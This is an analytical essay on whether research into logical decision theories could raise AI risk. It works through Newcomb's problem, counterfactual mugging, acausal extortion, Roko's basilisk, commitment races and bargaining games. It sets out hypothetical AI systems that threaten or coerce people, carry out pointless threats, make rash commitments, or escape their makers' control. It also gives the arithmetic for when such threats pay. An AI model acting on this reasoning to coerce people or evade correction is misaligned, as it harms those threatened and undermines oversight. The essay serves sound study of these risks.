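# Whether decision theory research can increase AI risk

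## What the research is and how it could do harm

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, company or computer program, should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. Economists and engineers use most of the subject without controversy. Their rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. They calculate this by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

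A much smaller and newer branch of decision theory studies agents that can predict one another or that run the same reasoning. It has attracted AI safety researchers because AI systems could easily be such agents, since anyone who has a program can copy it or run it in advance to see what it does. Several of these researchers took up the subject hoping to make AI safer. Some have also come to fear that the work could make AI more dangerous by opening agents to extortion, encouraging AI systems to make rash binding commitments, or exposing systems to ideas they cannot yet handle. Others find these dangers speculative and think that caution about them has held back useful work. The disagreement depends on a few ideas, the oldest of which comes from a puzzle about two boxes.

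### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this version. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

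| | Box B is full | Box B is empty | Expected value by EDT's reckoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The last column is for *evidential decision theory* (EDT), on which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Given that she takes only box B, it is 99% likely that the million is there, so that option is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, it is 99% likely that box B is empty, so that option is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. With these prizes, she would do the same for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, and ordinary people often do slightly better than chance when they guess what others will do.

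On *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose physical effects are best. Her choice now cannot change what is in box B. If *p* is her probability that the million is already inside, box B alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Because the predictor's accuracy does not affect this comparison, even a predictor who is certain to be right gives the causal theorist no reason to change her mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. She takes both boxes, the predictor has foreseen it, and she usually gets $1,000.

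Causal decision theorists know that they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. They answer that the predictor pays people for being irrational, and that a rational person can't be blamed for losing such a contest. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor cares only about which boxes people will take, not how they reason, so anyone who predictably takes one box can collect the million.

Both camps agree that if the agent could make a *commitment*, a binding restriction on her own later choices, before the predictor looked at her, CDT would favour committing to one box, since the commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box. Yudkowsky (2010) went further in *Timeless Decision Theory*, arguing that an agent that follows CDT or EDT and can rewrite itself will, on a large class of problems, choose to imitate an agent that follows his theory. If he is right, a sufficiently capable AI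 system could arrive at some such behaviour without any help from philosophers, which bears on how much harm their research could do.

### Logical decision theory and acausal influence

EDT gives the profitable answer in Newcomb's problem but a bad answer in some other cases. In one such case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking. An agent who follows simple EDT refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though refusing does nothing for her health. Some defenders of EDT deny that it has this result. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a rule that tells the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the lesion case. They distinguished the two cases by noting that the predictor contains a model of the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not.

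Yudkowsky and Soares's clearest example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her exact mental duplicate, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000; if only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Two CDT agents defect, since neither can affect what happens in the other room, and get $1,000 each. An agent of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares favour recognises that she and her twin are reasoning in the same way and must reach the same conclusion. She asks which shared conclusion would be better, and cooperates. On their account, the agent in Newcomb's problem also has a kind of twin, the predictor's model of her. They compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although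 neither affects the other.

*Logical decision theory* (LDT) is the family of theories on which an agent treats her choice as fixing the output of a computation that others may also be running or predicting. Arbital's *Logical decision theories*, an entry in an online reference work, summarises their common core as "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, is one member. The twins' influence on each other is *acausal* because they have no physical contact and are linked only by their reasoning. Writers in this field discuss acausal trade, where each party does what the other would want because it expects the other to reason likewise, and acausal threats, where one party expects another to work out for itself that it faces punishment. The strength of such a link depends on how closely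 the parties resemble or can model each other, and exact twins are the most favourable case.

### Counterfactual mugging and updatelessness

In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know what is in the box. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) removes that uncertainty. Omega, a perfectly honest being that predicts people reliably, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again.

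Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit. CDT and EDT agents both refuse at this stage, though both would have committed to paying if asked before the toss.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the member of the LDT family in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation, even if doing so now leaves it worse off. In the coin-flip case, an updateless agent pays. It knows that the coin came up tails, and it may act differently on heads and on tails, but it still gives weight to the heads case when it decides.

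In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) worked out how a machine might do this. He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code. The world is a larger program that runs this code at various points, one of which is inside Omega's prediction. For each answer it might give, the algorithm works out how the whole program would run, and it chooses the answer with the best total across the heads and tails branches. It never sets the probability of either branch to zero. Dai acknowledged that he was assuming away two hard problems: how an agent should form beliefs about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, and how anyone could translate human preferences into preferences about programs.

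Readers of Nesov's post soon found a problem. Suppose there is also a being that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega, and let *p* be the chance of meeting that being instead. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only while *p* is below about 33%. An updateless agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it held at the outset, so if it fixed its policy while its beliefs were crude, it would keep acting on them.

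Another reader proposed a version in which Omega would have revealed how to build a friendly AI, and now asks for the murder of fifteen people. Someone replied that, given a trustworthy Omega, he would of course do it. The exchange was at least half a joke, but the reasoning is the same as with the $100. An agent that keeps to its policy even when doing so leaves it worse off now will pay Omega, and it will also carry out a threat that has become pointless. Its willingness to carry out such threats helps it in bargaining but is dangerous to everyone else.

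### Who does the work, and how settled it is

Academic philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem since Nozick's article, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished CDT from EDT in 1978. The logical theories mostly developed outside academic philosophy. Nesov and Dai published their posts on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, in March and August 2009. The Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's paper in 2010. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that made the subject part of its research programme. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group concerned with conflict involving advanced AI and the suffering it might cause, has also worked on it.

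Academic decision theorists and the rationality community have only occasionally engaged with each other's work. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Yet in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill observed that many in the rationality community took the theory very seriously while academic decision theorists did not, and he largely agreed with the academics.

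Supporters disagree about how much the research has achieved. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), a blog post announcing an earlier version of the Levinstein and Soares article, presented FDT as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. Dai (2023) disagreed with this framing in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He wrote that one large open problem had become many, and that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. In one of his examples, a few CDT agents are hidden in a population made up mostly of LDT agents. When the agents are paired at random for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agents do better because they defect against partners who cooperate. Another problem he raised is that UDT requires an agent to have access to its own source code, which humans lack.

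Dai, who founded UDT, has since written that he does not endorse using FDT, UDT or LDT in practice because he is very confused about how to apply them. He relies on a mixture that includes ordinary game theory built on CDT and common-sense ethics, and he guesses that human decisions have very little logical correlation with one another. His refusal to rely on UDT is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know how a real agent should apply it. His caution is less reassuring about AI, because a system could do damage by acting on a theory that is incorrect or incomplete.

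### Routes from research to harm

*Extortion* means obtaining a concession by threatening an act that would leave the threatener worse off. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) gives an example in which Stormy has discovered Donald's indiscretion. If he refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, the secret comes out and both suffer, so he does better to pay. She knows this, so she blackmails him. If she knew he would refuse regardless, she would leave him alone. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents following functional decision theory (FDT) would refuse in this way. The fear is that some agents will take seriously the reasoning of parties they have never met without also learning to refuse threats, which would give those parties someone to threaten. In 2010, for example, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who foresaw it and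 did not help to build it.

*Rash commitment* is a danger whenever the party that commits first gets the better deal. Each party then gains by committing before the others, and all of them may commit before they have thought enough. This is called a commitment race. UDT is relevant because an updateless agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

The remaining way the research could do harm is by spreading ideas. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Most of this literature is public, and language models learn from public text, so an AI system might start using acausal reasoning before it, or the people responsible for it, could tell a sound application from a foolish one.

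Of each route one can ask:

1. Would the harm follow if an agent adopted the idea?
2. Would the research cause an adoption that would not otherwise happen, or not so soon?
3. Does the same research also reduce the harm?

These questions need separate answers. A proof that updateless agents fall into ruinous commitment races would not show whether a forum post makes such agents more common. If Yudkowsky is right that capable agents will rewrite themselves to be more updateless anyway, research may change little except when that happens. The timing could still matter a good deal, because developers can retrain a weak system more easily than a strong one. But earlier is not necessarily worse, since an error that surfaces while developers can still correct the system may be better than the same error later.

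The research can also help make AI safer. LessWrong's wiki entry *updateless decision theory* gives a safety reason for the work: an AI that would refuse Omega today but would have agreed yesterday has an incentive to modify itself, and such self-modification is risky. Designers who understood the problem might avoid building a system with that incentive. Similarly, working out how a threat could succeed against one kind of agent helps in finding a kind against which it would fail.

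## Extortion of agents that model their threateners

Blackmail is a gamble for the blackmailer. If the victim gives in, the blackmailer gains something. If the victim refuses, the blackmailer has to back down or bear the cost of carrying out the threat. Let *g* be the gain, *c* the cost, and *p* the probability that the victim gives in. A blackmailer who always follows through after a refusal does better by threatening than by doing nothing when

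*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

The threat is worth making when *p* is greater than *c* / (*g* + *c*). With a gain of 10 and a cost of 2, the threshold is 2/12, or one in six, so it is worth threatening someone who gives in one time in five but not someone who gives in one time in ten.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses three quantities to judge whether extortion will work, one of which is the ratio of gain to cost. In its main example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Her ratio is 2, so the threat is profitable on average if Bob would give in more than a third of the time. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, he would have to give in more than five times in six.

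Paying costs Bob $1,000, and refusing costs him $10,000 if the threatener presses the button, so he does better to pay if he thinks the chance of her pressing it is above 10%. That threshold would be 90% if she demanded $9,000 and 0.1% if she demanded $10, so small demands backed by large threats are harder to refuse.

But if her victim refuses, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing. Any threat that would hurt the threatener to carry out is somewhat implausible for this reason. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways around the problem. The threatener can bind herself irrevocably, put up something she will forfeit if she backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, whether or not she is. Logical decision theories might add a fifth, since an updateless agent can carry out a threat that has become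 pointless. Decision theory research could therefore make some agents better at threatening and others easier to threaten.

### Threats without a message

An acausal threatener cannot send its victim a demand, as an ordinary blackmailer does. It can influence only a target that works out for itself that the threatener exists or will exist, what it wants, and what it would do after a refusal. An agent that never reasons about such parties has a *p* of zero, so a threatener loses something and gains nothing by threatening it. If the agent then learns the theory and starts to think about who might be threatening it, *p* may rise. This is the basic reason to think that decision theory research could expose people or AI systems to extortion.

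A threatener that can tell who has reasoned about it can profit from threatening those people even if they are rare. If one potential target in a hundred ever reasons about the threatener, *p* across the whole population is at most 1%, and threatening everybody is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 99 times the cost. But if the threatener targets only the people who have reasoned about it, the threshold is one in six again, however few they are. Their rarity protects them only by reducing the total it can extract.

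A target can be vulnerable even if it follows an ordinary decision theory. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article on Roko's argument, explains the mechanism with another Alice, who lives now, and a program called Bob, which will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that he will run. She has an ordinary causal reason to leave the money, because doing so will lead to better treatment. Bob does need an unusual theory, because Alice has already made her choice by the time he runs. If he followed CDT, he would not use any resources to reward or punish her, and Alice would see this in his code and keep her money.

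Even when both parties can model each other, it is not obvious which of them will get their way. In *The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post about a model of Yudkowsky's, a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100 units of utility. If she pays, 10 units move from her to him. The baron chooses one of four policies, and the countess chooses her best reply to it.

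| Baron's policy | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Silent | Silent | Do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Tell whatever she does | Reveal | Reveal | Do not pay | −100, −100 |
| Tell only if she pays | Reveal | Silent | Do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |

The baron works down the list and picks blackmail. He can ignore the harm he would suffer from revealing the affair only because he is certain that the countess will pay. With that certainty, he could also threaten to burn down his palace or switch on a hostile AI. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the inequality requires *p* to be above 91%, and if carrying out the threat would harm him a hundred times as much, it requires 99.9%. A threatener that overestimated the accuracy of its predictions could do great damage to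 bystanders as well as to its target.

The baron wins because the countess treats his policy as fixed, while he treats hers as a response to his. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the person choosing boxes. Two agents cannot both have this advantage over each other. A commenter on the post asked what would stop the countess from committing in advance never to respond to blackmail. Someone answered that whoever commits first wins, and someone else objected that "first" means little for a program, because its source code already determines how it will respond to every threat.

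### A policy of refusal

An agent that understands this can adopt a policy of refusing, even when giving in would lead to a better outcome in a particular case. In Schwarz's example, *p* is zero once Stormy knows that Donald will refuse. UDT reaches this policy without a special rule about blackmail, because it compares policies, and a policy of refusing attracts fewer threats.

A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argued that updatelessness is the kind of thinking that stops information from harming an agent. On this view, a rational agent should have nothing to fear from learning something unless another agent punishes it for learning and is itself worse off for doing so. If that is right, the research that makes an agent reachable by threats also contains the defence against them.

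How well refusal works depends on how many threateners ignore it. Suppose Bob again faces a demand of $1,000 and a threat of $10,000, and every threatener he meets would threaten someone who pays, while a fraction *m* would also threaten a refuser and follow through. Paying costs him $1,000 per threatener, and refusing costs an average of *m* × $10,000. Refusing is the better policy if *m* is below one in ten. If the demand were $10, *m* would have to be below one in a thousand.

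*m* can be high because threateners predict poorly. Criminals who send ransomware to thousands of companies cannot check each company's policy, so they go by the average. A company that refuses to pay gets no protection from its own policy unless many others also refuse. Prediction is harder for acausal threats, since the threatener has to work out the target's policy without any contact, but it may still act on a bad guess.

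Some threateners might also commit to following through whatever the target's policy is. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse, and the threatener might foresee this and give up. It is just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to following through, and the target foresees this and gives in. The essay finds no obvious solution even in this idealised case. If every target refuses, a threatener that always follows through loses *c* each time and gains nothing, but this deters only a threatener that looked at the population of targets before committing.

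*Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that whichever agent is worse at predicting the other can have the advantage, because it can make commitments that the better predictor can verify. For example, a person who cannot predict a powerful AI system could still refuse its demands, and the system would know that the refusal was real.

Refusal is also difficult for a target with many copies that may not all act alike. In *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted to LessWrong, a self-described newcomer points out that people cannot commit themselves with complete certainty. If there are vast numbers of copies of someone, in simulations or in other branches of the universe, some of them will presumably give in. The questioner concludes that the blackmailer can expect at least a small profit. This leaves out the cost of punishing the copies that refuse. If the blackmailer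 gains 10 from each copy that gives in and spends 2 punishing each copy that refuses, one copy in six has to give in for it to break even. If only one in a million does, the gain has to be about a million times the cost.

Something similar happens with governments. The G8 countries signed a commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, only the United States and Britain have kept to it. A kidnapper who knows this has a reason to take hostages from any G8 country, particularly if he cannot tell their citizens apart beforehand.

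Besides refusing to give in, a target can deter extortion by threatening to retaliate. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost Alice $2,500 instead of $500, and Bob would have to give in 71% of the time for the threat to pay, up from a third. This only works if Bob can reach Alice, and an acausal target may have no way of reaching its threatener. Logical decision theory may also discourage the threatener directly. If Alice thinks that other agents reason as she does, her own decision to extort is evidence that others will extort her. And if she judges policies as though she could have been either the threatener or the target, she may decide never to extort anyone, even when she has the button.

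### Roko's argument

Roko's post of July 2010 applied these ideas to an AI that its designers would have intended to be good. Yudkowsky had proposed that a very powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, which he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Roko reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Such an AI would do a great deal of good, so it would want to exist as soon as possible.
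2. It would come sooner, and be more likely to come at all, if people gave more money to reducing the risk of human extinction.
3. If it had a policy of punishing people who knew about that risk and did not give all their disposable income, some who foresaw the policy would give more.
4. An AI that followed a logical decision theory could keep to this policy, although the donations would be in the past by the time it existed.
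5. It would concentrate on people who had thought about this very argument, since they would be best able to model it.

Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust but thought it the kind of injustice a utilitarian would accept. He concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. People often retell the argument as an appeal for donations, which *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* corrects. When a commenter told Roko that threats of torture were more likely to bring the Singularity Institute a mob with pitchforks than more money, he answered that he was on the side of the mob.

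Yudkowsky deleted the post. Most readers who discussed it rejected the argument, usually objecting to step 4 on the grounds that once the AI exists, torturing people for what they failed to do uses up resources and changes nothing. In 2014, Yudkowsky acknowledged that this objection was weaker than it looked, because it relies on CDT. By the same reasoning, the twins in the prisoner's dilemma should defect, so anyone who thinks CDT is wrong about the twins cannot use it to dismiss Roko's argument.

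Yudkowsky's own objection was that nobody on Earth knew enough to make themselves a target, even if they tried. Even two agents that both want to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma have to know a good deal about each other before his theory tells them to do so. In Roko's case, the AI's ideal outcome is for people to believe the threat and donate, after which it punishes nobody. It would have a reason to follow through only if people could distinguish an AI that really would punish from one that merely wanted them to think so. No one can do this, so people will donate the same amount in either case and the AI gains nothing from real punishment. Someone who realises this has no reason to donate out of fear.

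A reader later wondered whether the AI might torture people anyway if doing so made their cooperation even slightly more likely. But torture would have to make cooperation more likely than the expectation of torture already does, and people who cannot tell an AI that would torture them from one that would not will expect the same thing whichever kind will exist.

Yudkowsky also objected that an AI built on humanity's considered values would obviously not torture people. In 2010 he wrote that there was an obvious equilibrium in which agents accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at blackmail, but that it still needed a proof. According to LessWrong's wiki article, nobody had yet formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium, and nobody had shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail. An ideal agent's immunity to blackmail is therefore a reasonable conjecture.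 The claim that humans are safe from Roko's AI has better support, because it depends only on how little they know about such an AI.

### After AI systems can model each other

Raymond Arnold's *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) also centres on the argument from ignorance. LessWrong's moderators hear from a newly worried user about once a month, and Arnold wrote the piece for these users. He argues that acausal extortion does not work on humans because making a specific, conditional deal with a future AI would require simulating it in great detail. He would want at least a planet-sized brain for that, and he says that vaguely imagining such an AI does not count.

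He adds that if acausal threats are dangerous, thinking about them makes things worse, and if they are not, worrying about them is a waste of time. This is sensible advice for an anxious person, who is unlikely to find a new defence by worrying, but it is a poor guide to research policy because studying threats might reveal how to make them fail. The distress is well attested. Roko reported that someone at the Singularity Institute had had terrible nightmares about the idea, and a person can suffer in this way whether or not any threat could work.

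The first commenter on the piece agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AI systems probably fails, but worried about what happens once advanced AI exists, because the argument would then no longer apply. This seems to me the argument's main weakness.

AI systems can have knowledge of each other that humans lack. Copies of one program know each other's code, and developers might let different systems inspect each other. Yudkowsky himself allowed that two AI agents that knew each other well enough and strongly wanted to cooperate might manage to do so. The same knowledge would let a target check that a threat was real. The target's safety would then depend on a policy of refusing threats, which has the limits already described.

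The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose work Arnold quotes at length, is more confident. He believes that no powerful information hazard about acausal trade remains after clear and careful reasoning. He argues, in part, that stories about acausal trade rely too much on simulation. If two civilisations try to simulate each other simulating each other, the simulations never finish, but each civilisation can write a short proof about the other.

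One such proof uses a result called Payor's lemma. Read □*x* as "there is a proof of *x*", and let *x* be the statement that every party keeps its side of an agreement. Each party adopts the rule that it will keep its side if there is a proof that □*x* implies *x*. Together, these rules give □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. The rest takes a few steps:

1. If *x* is true, then "□*x* implies *x*" is trivially true, so a proof of *x* can be turned into a proof of □*x* → *x*.
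2. By the parties' rules, a proof of □*x* → *x* is enough to make *x* true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together prove that □*x* implies *x*.
4. The condition in the rules is now satisfied, so every party keeps its side.

No party in this argument simulates another. One of Arnold's anxious readers found this more frightening than the original story, and with some reason, since reasoning about distant agents that takes little computation could help a threatener as well as a trader. But the proof works only if every party adopts the rule for that particular *x*. A target can adopt it for agreements that benefit both sides and decline to adopt it for "I pay and you spare me".

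Critch also thinks it is a mistake to consider only one threatener and one target. If distant civilisations can reason about one another, there are probably many of them, and he expects them to settle on shared norms, much as moral philosophers look for principles that others could accept. He expects respect for boundaries, such as not entering another's territory without consent, to be among the most common norms. Extortion would presumably violate such a norm, so a threatener would have to contend with other civilisations as well as its target.

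This picture is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Nobody knows what distant civilisations are like, and if many of them consist of AI systems that escaped their makers' control, they may have settled on less agreeable norms. Critch strongly suspects that the norms would not restrain AI systems automatically. His conclusion is also about careful reasoners, whereas the danger from spreading the ideas comes mostly from careless ones. He accepts reports that thinking about acausal trade has harmed people's mental health, and blames the way others have presented the subject.

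### Rival threateners

Someone who imagines a distant being that will punish her unless she does X can just as easily imagine one that will punish her for doing X. This resembles a familiar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The objection is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish belief in the others.

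Suppose she assigns probability *w*₁ to a being that will inflict harm *H* unless she does X, and *w*₂ to a being that will inflict the same harm if she does X. Doing X reduces her expected harm by (*w*₁ − *w*₂) × *H*. If the two probabilities are about equal, she has no reason to do X, however large *H* is. The objection works only if she has no good grounds for thinking one probability is larger, but the two need not be exactly equal.

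*Is acausal extortion possible?* replies that the demands would not be random, because agents with very different final aims tend to want some of the same things as means to those aims. But those things are usually resources such as energy and materials, and a being in an unreachable universe cannot use resources that are here. It could only want people here to bring about its final aims, and final aims are what such beings would differ on most.

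The newcomer also complained that the objection is little comfort because it implies that a person will be tortured whatever they do. Even then, there would be no reason to obey, and the threateners would gain nothing from threats that influence nobody. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes a similar argument about several extortionists who bid against each other with ever larger threats. A target cannot satisfy them all, so some might carry out their threats. But giving in to one does little to protect the target from the others, which makes refusing more attractive, so the essay tentatively concludes that such auctions would not work well.

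The objection is much weaker when the target has good evidence about a particular threatener. An AI system that has read a rival's code can consider that rival more likely than the countless threateners it can only imagine, so the imagined ones don't protect it from the rival.

### Enormous stakes

The remaining reply to the sceptics is that a small probability may not matter if the stakes are large enough. In the newcomer's scenario, an alien controls an obedient superintelligence, uses it to run an enormous number of simulations of you, and will torture them all unless you do X. Since the simulations have the same experiences as you, you cannot tell whether you are one of them. You only have to model the alien, not the superintelligence. The newcomer adds that if every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, such an alien exists somewhere and can make up for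 the rarity of its branch by running more simulations.

A one in 10²⁰ chance of 10³⁰ units of harm is an expected harm of 10¹⁰ units. That arithmetic is correct as far as it goes, so the low probability of acausal threats is not enough by itself to refute the argument for taking them seriously.

But the large number also multiplies the harm from the alien that wants the opposite. Raising *H* does not show which of *w*₁ and *w*₂ is larger, and until that is known, a larger *H* gives no more reason to do X than to avoid it. Nor does it help that the alien is easier to model than a superintelligence, because the hard part is knowing which aliens exist and what they want.

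Larger threats also take more resources to carry out. In the example at the start of this section, the threatener gained 10 if the target gave in and lost 2 if it followed through. If the threat is a thousand times larger and the loss grows in proportion, to 2,000, the threat is worth making only if the target gives in more than 99.5% of the time. For a threat a million times larger, the figure is 99.9995%. The threatener has to enlarge the threat to overcome the target's doubts, but it then needs the target to be almost certain to give in. A rich threatener with cheap computing could afford some very large threats, but not arbitrarily large ones. It could avoid the loss by bluffing, in which case no one would be tortured.

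Given these points, enormous stakes are a weak reason to obey an imagined threatener, but a better reason to worry about how an AI system weighs tiny probabilities. A system that multiplied every probability by unbounded stakes might act on such a threat even though the case for doing so was poor. A stranger could exploit it with an email that promised or threatened something vast enough, even if the system knew nothing about acausal reasoning.

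## What agents without the theory stand to lose

An agent that never thinks about acausal threateners is safe from them, but Yudkowsky argues that a CDT agent can lose nearly everything in a bargain with an LDT agent. If he is right, decision theory research protects AI systems by showing designers how CDT fails.

### Dividing ten dollars

Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. An experimenter puts up $10 for two players, and the proposer offers the responder a share. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if he refuses, both get nothing. They play only once. Many real bargains have this form. Suppose the only used car for sale in town is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, but if they can't agree on how to divide the $3,000 gain, neither gets any of it.

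A responder who follows CDT accepts an offer of one cent, because refusing gets him nothing. A responder who follows EDT also accepts, because once he has seen the offer, refusing it would provide no new evidence about how much the proposer decided to give him.

An LDT responder also considers how the proposer chose her offer. If she predicted his reply, his policy for replying helped determine her offer. He therefore compares policies, and against a CDT proposer the best one is to refuse anything below $9.99. She treats his policy as fixed, as the countess does with the baron, and foresees that offering $9.98 will get her nothing while offering $9.99 will leave her one cent, so she offers $9.99. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky 2016) works through the pairings in whole dollars. The table gives the equivalent results in cents for players who can predict each other reliably.

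| Proposer | Responder | Proposer keeps | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | $9.99 | $0.01 |
| LDT | CDT | $9.99 | $0.01 |
| CDT | LDT | $0.01 | $9.99 |
| LDT | LDT | No agreed answer | No agreed answer |

Nobody has derived from a formal theory how two LDT players should split the $10. If each follows the policy it would have committed to, each would like to have committed first. Yudkowsky informally suggests that a responder who considers $5 fair should always accept $5 and accept smaller offers only some of the time. If he accepts $4 with 83% probability, the proposer can expect 0.83 × $6 = $4.98 from offering it, slightly less than the $5 she would get from an even split. She therefore gains nothing by offering less, and two players whose ideas of fairness differ by a few cents will still usually reach a deal.

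People who have never heard of LDT behave a little like this. In experimental results that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and only 20% of $1 offers. A proposer who offered $1 could therefore expect 0.2 × $9 = $1.80, compared with $4.80 from an even split. An agent can be hard to exploit without knowing the theory, but one that strictly follows CDT and accepts any offer is vulnerable.

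The demand for $9.99 is also a form of extortion, since refusing $5 costs the responder $5. If proposers who won't give in would have offered an even split, holding out for $9.99 beats accepting $5 only when more than half of all proposers give in. The demand would almost always fail against people. It is profitable only if strict CDT proposers are common or the responder can identify them.

### Son-of-CDT

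A capable CDT agent might notice this problem and change itself. Writers on LDT call the successor it would build or become *Son-of-CDT*, and argue that it would fix only part of the problem.

Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and will later play Newcomb's problem with two predictors. The first will examine it at 8 a.m., so the rewrite can affect her prediction, and CDT favours a successor that takes only one box from her. The second examined it at 6 a.m. and has already filled her opaque box or left it empty. The rewrite can't change that, so CDT favours a successor that takes both of her boxes. The successor, called son-of-CDT, therefore acts like an LDT agent towards predictions made after 7 a.m. and like a CDT agent towards earlier ones.

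*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) traces this kind of mistake to the way CDT represents a choice. A CDT agent's causal map of a problem includes its act but leaves out the decision procedure that produces the act. If another procedure reliably gives matching results, and neither physically affects the other, the agent treats the results as independent. The agent makes the same mistake when it designs a successor, because that is also an act.

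Suppose that an LDT responder worked out before 7 a.m. what the CDT agent would do, including what it would build. He adopts a policy of refusing less than $9.99 from the agent and from its successor. The CDT agent foresees this policy and believes that it cannot change it. A successor that insisted on an even split would get nothing, so the agent builds one that will pay the $9.99. But the responder adopted his policy only because he had predicted this. He would have gained nothing by holding out if the agent were going to build a successor that refused to pay. Yudkowsky concludes that CDT agents lose every contest of commitments with LDT agents, and that the agents they build lose too.

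### Cohen's objections

Michael Cohen, who said he agreed with MIRI on almost everything else, challenged this argument in a 2018 Facebook discussion. He thought it more than 99% likely that a superintelligent CDT agent with the right aims would secure humanity's future. If it were the first superintelligence, it would have no LDT rival yet and could prevent any from arising. He added that an AI unable to prevent rivals would not have made humanity safe anyway, and that once designers knew how to build one that could, a better decision theory would add nothing.

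This is a good reply for rivals on Earth, as long as one system gets so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. If several developers have comparable systems, those systems will have to bargain. Even a dominant system could not stop LDT agents from arising in distant civilisations. It is much less clear what the system could lose to those agents, since they would have to know a great deal about it.

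Cohen also doubted that anyone could say which agents count as a CDT agent's successors. They can't be all the agents that come into existence after a CDT agent, because some human has surely followed CDT already. He asked whether an LDT system would receive only one cent if its human creator had an ancestor who followed CDT. And if LDT agents would treat some kinds of new agent fairly, a CDT agent could build one of those. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to converge on building. Cohen was not persuaded, because what a CDT agent builds depends on which rivals it expects to meet.

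Another participant, Linda Linsefors, asked how the LDT agent would know where its opponent came from. A successor that hid its history, or left the LDT agent unsure about it, might escape.

These objections show how much Yudkowsky's argument assumes, though they don't refute it. The LDT agent has to recognise a CDT agent's successor, refuse good offers from it that it would accept from an otherwise identical agent with a different origin, and accept the losses from those refusals. An LDT agent with complete knowledge might be able to do this profitably, but one that could only guess at its partners' origins would often turn down $5 and gain nothing by it.

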